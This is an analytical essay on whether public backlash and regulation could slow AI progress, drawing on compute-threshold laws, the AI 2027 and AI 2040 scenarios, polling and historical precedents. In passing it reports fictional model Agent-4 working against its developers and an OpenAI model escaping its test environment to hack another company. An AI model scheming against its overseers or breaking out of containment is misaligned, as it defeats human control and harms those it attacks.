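At k = 0.6, regulation eventually stops AI progress, but only after AGI has arrived. Stopping progress before AGI requires k above 0.625, so the ratio has to be above 1.25, not just above 1. The date is also very sensitive to k in this region. If a modeller could only place k between 0.5 and 0.65, the result could be anything from eight years to never.

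WillPetillo and colleagues note that the other variables in their small model change only the timing and the final level. But the final level can determine whether AGI arrives at all. If regulation starts two years late in the case with k = 1, C has already reached 2.7 by then and levels off at 5.4 instead of 2. A permanent lag, where R always responds to the gap as it stood some years earlier, can be worse. With a = 0.5 and k = 1, the gap settles only if the lag is under about 1.2 years. With a longer lag, regulation overshoots and undershoots by growing amounts.

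For capability to level off, regulation must also never fade. Suppose R loses 5% of its value each year as exemptions pile up and enforcement slackens. With k = 1, capability then ends up growing by about 4% per year and reaches AGI after about 25 years. Any steady rate of fading, however small, eventually brings back exponential growth in these equations.

The assumption that a is constant is also generous. If AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, growth accelerates, as in the baseline model of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In the limiter model, a would then rise over time, and a society with a fixed k could fall behind after years of keeping up.

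### What the index should measure

A model of politics needs an index that officials and voters respond to, which may not be the best measure of danger. Existing laws at least show which numbers legislators have been willing to use.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing power as the trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and also singles out developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The United States Studies Centre, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted only three models above these thresholds. Crossing them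 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but doesn't stop anyone from training a model. SB 53 therefore slows AI progress very little, if at all, and is more useful as evidence of which measures lawmakers use to trigger regulation.

Compute is easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable model will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A trigger function based on raw compute would then miss a system as capable as one that had set it off four years earlier.

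Officials can also change the threshold, so A* is not a constant. The European threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Bertuzzi had earlier reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to spare local firms. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. If officials raised the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grew, the law would cover only the few largest models, however capable AI became.

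New York replaced one of the thresholds in its AI law before the law took effect. The RAISE Act originally covered models with more than 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026, which bring the law into line with California's. The amendments replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue test and reduced the penalties, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The law applies from January 2027.

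Revenue is a good measure of how many people use AI and how much money is at stake, and accountants already audit it. But a company that keeps its best model for internal research earns nothing directly from that model. A fixed revenue threshold also gives no further information about progress once the leading companies have passed it.

Benchmarks measure capability more directly, and Article 51 allows the Commission to use them. However, their scores cannot exceed 100%, so an index made from a fixed set of tests stops rising while AI keeps improving. METR's time horizon avoids that ceiling. The automation of AI research may be the best early sign of acceleration, but AI companies hold most of the data on it. It can also be a misleading sign because, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance if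 there is a hard limit on what models can do.

*AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, measures the time left instead. It would set the line for a pause so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The idea is modeled on the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. If dangerous AI is six steps away and each step takes six months, there are three years left. If steps speed up to three months, only 18 months are left, and the trigger fires although capability hasn't changed. The drawback is that the index is itself a forecast, so people will disagree about it. *AI breakout time* acknowledges this and asks for two to three years in the hope of actually getting one year. It also estimates that full automation of AI research is only one to two years away. The line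 would therefore already be behind the current frontier, and the proposal includes destroying the weights of some existing models.

### Which numbers a modeller could estimate

The parameters that describe AI are easier to estimate. Trends in compute and time horizons give a rough idea of *a*. The incident reports that SB 53 requires should help with *r*, though counts will also change as companies learn what they have to report. Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A modeller could use that figure as the cut-off for a serious accident. Pollsters could estimate *μ* by asking the same question every month after an accident.

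The political parameters (q, h, m, w and k) are mostly guesses because there are so few past brakes to learn from. Climate research suggests that more data would help only to a limited extent. Moore and colleagues tried to estimate nine parameters using opinion polls and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The data helped them estimate how people influence one another's opinions, but were less useful for the policy parameters, beyond providing some evidence of status quo bias.

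They then ran the model 100,000 times, and the responsiveness of political institutions was among the factors that best explained the differences between runs. In just over 5% of runs, climate policy came decades late. Bury and colleagues had a similar problem. They call their social parameters "more speculative" than their physical ones, yet varying the speed at which people learn from each other changed peak warming by more than 1°C.

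Moore and colleagues could use the carbon price as a yearly measure of how strict each country's climate policy was. AI policy has no equivalent, since a disclosure rule, a ban on one use and a cap on training compute have no common unit. To fit k to data, researchers would first have to construct such a measure and decide how much weight to give each kind of policy.

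## Backlash in the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios

Scenario writers don't need a common unit for AI policy, because they decide directly what officials and voters do next. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. They still applied a trigger function of sorts, since at each point they had to judge whether the public was angry enough, and officials worried enough, for something to change. Readers have to infer this rule from the story.

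A scenario built from the most likely event at every step would leave out almost all policies that slow AI development. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, so such a scenario would never include it. But over the 30 months between *AI 2027*'s publication in April 2025 and October 2027, when its two endings diverge, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The team tried to correct for this by including some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

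### The political story of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By late 2026, the stock market has risen 30% that year, and AI has thrown the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil. A protest against AI in Washington draws 10,000 people, but nobody slows AI down in response.

In the spring of 2027, the government imposes rules that hinder OpenBrain, in response to Chinese espionage rather than public pressure. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models in February, and by May its defence contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff as a result, including people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. AI already does so much of the work that losing them has little effect on the company.

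In July, OpenBrain's American competitors lobby for immediate regulation to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain then releases a cheap model that is better than its typical employee. By then, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, but believes that slowing down would mean a catastrophic loss to China. It placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and focuses on winning the race.

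Officials also draw up plans to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. This would speed up the leading project, so it would be wrong to assume that every government intervention slows AI development.

In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs in September 2027 that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a whistleblower leaks their internal memo on the evidence to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The backlash is massive, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to it. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

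The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

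### Oversight without a slowdown

In AI 2027, public backlash leads to government oversight, but whether AI development slows depends on the rivalry with China. The chance of a slowdown is therefore the probability that the government takes some control, multiplied by the probability that it then uses that control to slow development. Public anger raises the first probability, while the second depends mostly on the American lead, which is only two months by October. The researchers and executives who want to continue argue that slowing down would give up that lead.

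The lead also limits how long a slowdown can last. Suppose backlash makes government oversight 80% likely, and the overseers delay development a quarter of the time, by the full two months. The chance of a delay is then 20%, and the expected delay is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days. Even if backlash made oversight certain, the expected delay would be only 15 days. A forecaster who accepts the rule behind *AI 2027* can almost ignore backlash when estimating dates, unless something weakens the rivalry.

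A two-month halt could still matter a great deal for safety. By September, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, so the halt would postpone about eight years' worth of research at the old pace. This speed also makes slow responses more harmful. If a month passes between the discovery that Agent-4 is suspect and the leak, the company makes about four years' worth of progress in that time.

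In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to slow down a little, and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. According to Lifland, the company has a lead of only a few months and can't be sure that its new systems are safe, though they turn out to be. Backlash leads to the committee's creation but doesn't determine its vote, since the protest, the polls and the leak are the same in both endings. If two of the six members who voted to continue in the other ending had switched sides, the majority would have favoured slowing down.

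Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They consider slowing down the better choice, but don't recommend the rest of the slowdown ending as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to show which decisions separated success from failure, and that a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a slowdown longer than two or three months, in case making AI safe took more time, but had trouble finding a realistic version because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were hard to justify.

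### AI 2040 assumes a deal

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China make a verified deal to slow down AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because both countries slow down together, neither loses its position, and the slowdown is no longer limited to a few months. The project calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

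Kokotajlo explained the scenario's politics in August on a podcast, Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which does some good but doesn't stop the race. By 2028, AI may be the most important issue in American politics, partly because AI companies could by then be spending more on data centres than the country spends on its military. The presidential candidates debate five plans:

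- **Plan D:** race ahead at full speed, which is the default.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months while keeping a lead over China.
- **Plan B:** slow down a little and also hold China back, through strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A:** make a verified deal with China, so that AI advances slowly and in the open.
- **Plan S:** shut it all down.

The scenario leaves the winner of the election open, but whoever wins carries out the plan they argued for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, adds that several "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model, finally convince the government that the situation is spiralling out of control. Analysts still warn that if America slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so a wise president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it shares many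 of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Alexander acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in *AI 2040*, while other countries have to behave believably. The scenario therefore mixes forecasts with assumptions. The team thinks AI could well dominate the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo says they aren't confident of it. They assume that the president then chooses Plan A. *AI 2040* can show what might follow from that choice, but it provides no evidence that public alarm would lead a president to make it.

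The timing is also tight. A president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029, and Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. If work began only after the inauguration, verification would start in 2030 or 2031. Without intervention, the scenario would already have reached superintelligence by then. Kokotajlo expects even faster progress. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, gives his median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, before the new president takes office.

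### The odds of Plan A

The AI 2040 team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports 3–15% for Plan A. The phrase "or something like it" may explain part of the difference. Both ranges imply that the team thinks its plan probably won't happen.

Kokotajlo changed his odds after an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The host of the Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D, in which there is no slowdown, from 30% to 20%. Forecasters rarely put numbers on the political effect of a single accident. Plan D lost ten percentage points and Plan A gained only three, so the other seven must have gone to other outcomes, which include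 much shorter slowdowns.

Friedman cites the project's estimate that a deal between the two countries would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The precedents in Astral Codex Ten are mixed, since the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the chance of a deal is 18%, as Kokotajlo estimates, the chance that the countries make one and keep it intact for ten years is about 9% (0.18 × 0.52). A forecaster who accepted these numbers would barely move the median date for superintelligence, but would put noticeably more probability on dates around 2040 and later.

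A collapse of the deal could also undo some of the delay. The earlier ten-step example assumed that progress resumes at its old pace after a halt, but under Plan A the world keeps building data centres. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, it would take about five weeks after a hundredfold increase. The plan therefore includes switches that let either country destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

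### Are the politics assumed?

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on. An alarmed president could not carry out Plan A alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Any of these could stop or delay a slowdown that most voters wanted. Friedman also objects that the scenario gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly able to command its industry and China open to independent auditors.

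His most serious objection is that the concessions that make Plan A attractive in Beijing are also the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. The plan gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead kept America well ahead, Beijing would see it as containment. This conflict would remain even if both governments fully accepted that superintelligence was dangerous, so more warning shots might not resolve it. Alexander's point about an enforced tie explains why China might sign, but makes it harder to see why America would.

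Kokotajlo's main defence is that the optimism is deliberate. He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fail when somebody works through them in detail, and that the scenario subjects Plan A to that test. This is a reasonable answer for some parts of the plan. Assuming that both presidents have signed is a good way to find out whether inspectors could catch cheating, but it can't test whether the presidents would sign, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

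He more readily accepts the criticism that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, and now thinks the scenario should have included more serious domestic regulation first. He sees plenty of demand for regulation at home regardless of what China does, and thinks a country that already restricts its own companies is more likely to get a deal. According to 80,000 Hours, another of his reasons is that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too.

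If he is right, the rule in *AI 2027* makes rivalry look like a stronger constraint than it is. Suppose America is six months ahead, roughly Kokotajlo's estimate of the real gap in August 2026, and stops completely. China catches up in six months if it continues at full speed, but takes a year if its progress falls to half speed because there is less American work to build on. Backlash could then slow American development for much longer before any treaty existed.

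Richard Ngo, another critic, argued that the project's work reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. He suggested that it might be better to reject the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo conceded on Lawfare that this might be right. The team had used the race framing because policymakers in Washington already think that way. If Ngo is right, modellers can't treat the strength of the rivalry as a fixed input, because it depends partly on what leaders believe about the race. An accident that made both governments fear their own AI more than each other could weaken the rivalry.

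One reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* thought the scenario underestimated how far politicians might go. The reader asked why, if both candidates keep trying to outdo each other on AI, one of them wouldn't promise to take over the AI companies. The United States once banned alcohol, so a drastic policy is possible even if many officials dislike it. After a takeover, the government could shut the projects down, or it could pool their computing power and go faster, as officials in *AI 2027* plan to do.

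Other readers wanted stricter measures, including a ban on sharing new AI research. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to a stricter approach if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the downsides. The AI Futures Project also described Plan S as a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Its recommendation therefore depends partly on how much political will it expects. A severe enough backlash could make a complete shutdown the relevant scenario, with a delay of decades rather than one decade.

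AI company employees have already behaved differently from those in *AI 2027*, whose protests protect OpenBrain's chief executive from the government. Soon after *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate internationally. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. One petition is weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a rule that went against their interests, but it suggests that *AI 2027* may have underestimated support within the industry for letting governments slow AI development.

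### What scenarios can add to a forecast

Scenarios are good at showing the order in which things have to happen. If the hazard rate in a model depends on a capability index, the chance of a brake on AI progress would jump in September 2027, when OpenBrain finishes Agent-4. In *AI 2027* it jumps in October, when the public finds out about the system. Voters can't react to a system they have never heard of, but a modeller could easily miss this when choosing the input to a trigger function. The scenario also separates getting oversight from using it, while a single hazard rate combines the two.

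A scenario's weakness is that it follows one path at a time. *AI 2027* reaches its vote only because a researcher leaks the memo, a newspaper publishes it, and the White House chooses a joint committee over several other responses. If each of these had a 60% chance given the one before, this path to the vote would have about a 22% chance. The 6–4 result also does not imply a 60% probability of racing. The two endings describe possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, and readers who remember only the more vivid one may greatly overestimate its likelihood.

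A more varied set of scenarios helps a little. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly for their diversity so that policymakers could test policies against all of them. In an AI winter, progress would slow without political intervention, so regulation prompted by backlash might change little. In an intelligence explosion, politicians could have only months to act. The five scenarios aren't necessarily equally likely, so a forecaster would still have to estimate the probability of each.

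War games could provide rough probabilities, because the same starting point can lead to different endings. If players slowed AI down in 8 of 25 games, for example, that would suggest a 32% chance of a slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 52%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that AI researchers playing senators behave differently from senators.

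Organisers also have to take inconvenient results seriously. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one, the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know and won the battle.

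## The argument that fast progress provokes its own slowdown

In *AI 2027*, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular and races on anyway. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, written soon after the scenario came out, Anton Leicht argues that real politicians would be very unlikely to let that happen. He claims more broadly that AI progress regulates its own speed, roughly as the body regulates its temperature. The faster AI improves and spreads, the more friction it creates, and the friction slows it down.

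Leicht compares AI to a sliding object, for which friction grows in proportion to the load, rather than proposing a fixed delay for every forecast. But proportional friction would be too weak for self-regulation, because the yearly hazard of a brake has to rise faster than speed does, as in the ten-step example.

### Three kinds of friction

Some of the friction comes from inside AI companies. A company whose product suddenly succeeds has to hire people for marketing, legal work, reliability and management, and large product businesses are often worse at inventing things than small research groups. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company like OpenAI would grow from a start-up into a world-defining enterprise in under two years. Leicht doubts that nimbler rivals would overtake such a company, because the leaders have guaranteed access to scarce chips. He considers this internal friction the weakest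 of his three effects.

Computing power is also limited, and the amount available in any year depends mostly on earlier decisions because chip factories and power stations take years to build. If AI suddenly becomes more useful, customers want more compute and less remains for research. Leicht points out that if an AI agent works twice as long on each task and people use it twice as much, it needs four times the compute, while efficiency gains might cut costs only threefold in a year.

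Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for customers and 60% for research, and its total compute is fixed for the year. Customers' share then rises to 53%, leaving 47% for research. If people used the agent four times as much, customers would want more compute than the company has. A government that took over the company would also have to divide compute between use and research, since it would want the best models in its armed forces as well as in the laboratory.

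Leicht's remaining channel is public backlash. He expects people to respond with fear and protest as they watch AI take over art, conversation and their own trades, and populists to campaign on those feelings.

Only the backlash can lead governments to slow AI. Company strain and compute shortages would slow it without government action, so a forecaster who wants to include them should lower the research input in the model and leave the hazard of a policy slowdown unchanged. Otherwise a chip shortage would look like evidence that governments respond to AI progress.

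### Earlier versions

Before Leicht, Trevor Klee argued that backlash would delay AGI. He entered his essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. Klee put it at 2%, though he admitted that he didn't understand how anyone could assign an exact probability. He expected an AI well short of AGI to cause a widely publicised mishap, after which public anger and regulation would delay AGI for decades. In one of his examples, a school's automated security system keeps the doors locked during a shooting, trapping students inside. Parents demand human overrides, which then become a requirement for all AI.

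If the 20% applies to a world without a crackdown, Klee's 2% requires a 90% chance of one long enough to delay AGI past 2043. His argument also depends little on speed, because a mishap could just as well follow slow progress. He expected China to crack down too, since its government has often sacrificed economic growth to protect its control.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than any law. If job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence led people to see AI research as evil, researchers would leave for other fields, investors would sell, and banks and law firms would turn AI companies away. Most of this slowdown would not depend on government policy. But Miller also expected stigma to make laws easier to pass and, if it took hold in both America and China, to make an international agreement feasible. One reader worried that people might turn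 against AI only when it was about to take their jobs, and that soon afterwards they would have no economic power left to use against it.

More recently, Genewein and colleagues described backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as affecting one another. For example, an accident might lead to a law requiring companies to report incidents, and the reports might then bring other accidents to public attention.

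Genewein and colleagues mainly discuss the path from AGI to superintelligence, and they leave open how large the slowdown would be. They also describe forces that work against it. Developers can move to countries with weaker rules. States that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist them tend to lose influence.

### Harm and blame

The backlash argument has four premises:

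1. Faster change hurts more people at once.
2. Those people notice, and they blame AI.
3. Politicians gain by acting.
4. What they do slows the development of AI, and not only its use.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about harm. Suppose AI displaces 10 million workers in total, and each needs two years to find a new job. If the losses are spread over 20 years, about one million people are out of work because of AI at any one time. If they are spread over five years, the number is four million, which is an increase proportional to speed. But with so many people looking for work, each might need three years instead of two, and the number would reach six million. Self-regulation requires harm to rise more than proportionally with speed, as it does in this last case.

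The relevant speed here is that of deployment, though. A model that improves quickly inside a laboratory displaces nobody outside it.

Many Americans already want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. In late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities in both parties thought it was too quick, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view.

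It is less clear how opinion has changed as models improved. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT introduced many people to capable chatbots. It was still about 50% in 2025, although models had improved greatly in the meantime. A trigger function in which public concern simply rises with capability would not have predicted this plateau.

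Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The question covers all technology, so the result doesn't show how many of them blame AI. Still, such a rise would follow from Leicht's argument if workers were noticing faster progress.

Backlash is also far from universal. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries are very worried. American opinion matters most for slowing American companies, but Miller's route to an international agreement also needs hostility to AI in China. Hostility in the West alone could strengthen the argument that slowing down would let China pull ahead.

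### What politicians stand to gain

People can want AI slowed down and still base their vote on other issues, such as prices. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup found a similar ranking, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

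AI ranks lower when people have to choose a single issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation. The difference between the 6% in spring and the 35% in October isn't evidence of a surge in interest, because the staff were guessing about voters and could pick only three issues. These polls don't show whether AI has become a higher priority as models have improved.

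Even so, AI could move enough votes to decide a close race. Suppose the 35% of people who consider AI important to their vote have the same views on its speed as the public as a whole. About 22% of the electorate would then care about the issue and think AI is moving too fast, against about 3% who care and think it is too slow. If one in ten people in each group switched parties over it, a candidate who promised to slow AI would gain about two percentage points. It would still be a mistake for that candidate to neglect the cost of living.

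Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. Labow reports that in the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested watching for a politician who turns diffuse anger about work lost to AI into a new coalition, as Donald Trump did with trade. Voters' lack of trust in either party gives such a politician an opening, but it could also mean that they don't expect anyone to act.

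Leicht considered it extremely likely that the Trump administration would crack down on AI if AI caused severe disruption, because the administration had promised to protect jobs. So far, Trump has instead opposed slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He has kept this position even though 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI and leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

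This shows that a president can ignore majority opinion on AI while most voters care more about other things. It doesn't refute Leicht, whose prediction concerned a world in which cheap AI workers had already hurt voters badly. Leicht also predicted that if the White House didn't act, a Democratic candidate in 2028 or the states would. The California and New York laws partly support this, though they mostly require disclosure and do little to slow development.

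Voters seem less worried about China than the president is. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A candidate might therefore lose less support by slowing AI than the White House in *AI 2027* believed. A real Chinese lead could change that quickly, since few voters have had reason to think about what it would mean.

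### From use to development

Angry workers may get a law that protects their jobs without restricting AI research. For example, a legislature could require a human accountant to sign each tax return while AI companies go on training larger models. Concern about human control of AI is a more direct reason to restrict development. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes. Respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer this way, and the question didn't specify how long the delay would be.

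Leicht argues that slowing the deployment of AI also slows its development, because it cuts the money for new models. The size of this effect depends on where that money comes from. If a company gets 70% of its research budget from customers and the rest from investors, and labour laws cut its revenue by a fifth, its research budget falls by 14%. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. If the company's budget grows at that rate, it makes up the loss in about two months.

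If the same laws frightened investors and halved the whole budget, the delay would be about nine months. A much longer delay would require the growth rate of spending to fall, not just its level. Limits on deployment could do that if they convinced investors that AI would never earn back its cost. Even then, the effect would take longer to reach a company with plenty of cash.

Local opposition to data centres can slow progress more directly, because it can limit the compute available for research without first reducing revenue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

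### How the loop could fail

Leicht considered four ways to escape the feedback and thought none of them particularly likely. One was that AI could speed up AI research enough to outpace the friction. He doubted this partly because many companies employ good software engineers without making major advances, but he accepted that his model might not persuade readers who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion. His doubts look weaker now that METR estimates AI has helped to roughly double Anthropic's rate of progress.

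AI could also relieve the pressure, for example by improving chip manufacturing or helping governments look after displaced workers. Leicht finds this more plausible and says that if his argument is wrong, this is a likely reason. If governments handled the transition well enough, fast change would hurt fewer people, and politicians would have less anger to use.

A company might instead keep its best models for internal research, giving the public little to react to. Leicht replies that AI companies will soon need investments worth a sizeable part of a major country's GDP, and that investors will first want to see AI working in the real world. This argument is convincing over several years but less so over one, because a company that had already raised the money could hold its models back for the last year before AGI, when a slowdown would matter most.

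Leicht's remaining case is AI that spreads outside the usual channels, as when people generate an image themselves instead of hiring a graphic designer. He expects this to stop working where money or health is at stake, because people then want institutions they trust. Bypassing designers removes an obstacle to deployment, but it may not prevent backlash, because the designers still lose the work and may be angrier that nobody consulted them.

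### Nuclear power, cloning and the power loom

Klee's main precedent is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The partial meltdown killed nobody, but 65,000 people attended a protest in Washington that May and 200,000 protested in New York in September. According to Klee, regulators authorised no construction of new American reactors between 1979 and 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled.

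The decline had started before the accident, however. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction had become much more expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident brought stricter rules and made a recovery harder, but utilities still finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction, and American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990.

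Nuclear power is a weak precedent for Klee's estimate, and a weaker one for Leicht's argument. The backlash hit an industry that was already in trouble, whereas a mishap in AI would hit one with rapidly growing investment and many customers. Nothing suggests that faster growth in nuclear power would have provoked more backlash. The slow effect on nuclear output is still a warning to forecasters, because existing projects can continue for years after a ban on new ones.

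Governments can restrict a technology before it hurts anyone, as they did with human cloning. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans, and many countries later banned it altogether. No one has since given credible evidence of a cloned baby. If the backlash argument is right, sudden advances in AI will likewise lead quickly to restrictions on research as well as use.

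But governments would give up far more by stopping AI than by stopping human cloning. Hardly any companies depended on human cloning, few people wanted it, and no government feared that a rival's clones would leave it defenceless. Most scientists also had their own reasons to stay away, since Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. The United States hardly needed a federal ban on human cloning and never passed one.

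Leicht contrasts weaving, which mechanised quickly and provoked violent uprisings, with farming, which changed slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. The contrast is too simple, because farming did not always change slowly and peacefully. In 1830, English farm labourers wrecked threshing machines across the south of the country after the machines had taken away much of their winter work. This may still support Leicht's point about sudden losses.

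The bigger difficulty for the argument is that backlash did not stop the spread of power looms. When workers known as Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against them. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. Fast change hurt people, and they blamed the machines, but politicians sided with the factory owners. Probably the best reason to expect a different outcome this time is that workers who lose their jobs to AI will be able to vote, which most weavers could not.

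Anyone can make a list of precedents look decisive by choosing the cases. Suppose 40 technologies faced serious hostility, and governments restricted ten of them. The other 30 spread anyway, and people may forget many of these because the hostility later faded. If people remember eight of the restricted technologies but only six of those that spread, 57% of the technologies on their list will have been restricted, compared with the true figure of 25%. The bias can also run the other way, because researchers may abandon a technology so early that nobody remembers it. If people remember only two of the restricted technologies and 15 of those that spread, the share on their list will be 12%.

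Neither list would show whether speed matters. To test that, researchers would need to choose technologies without knowing how the public reacted, so that the sample includes mundane ones nobody protested against, and then compare how fast each one spread with how much resistance it met.

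## Job losses as a trigger

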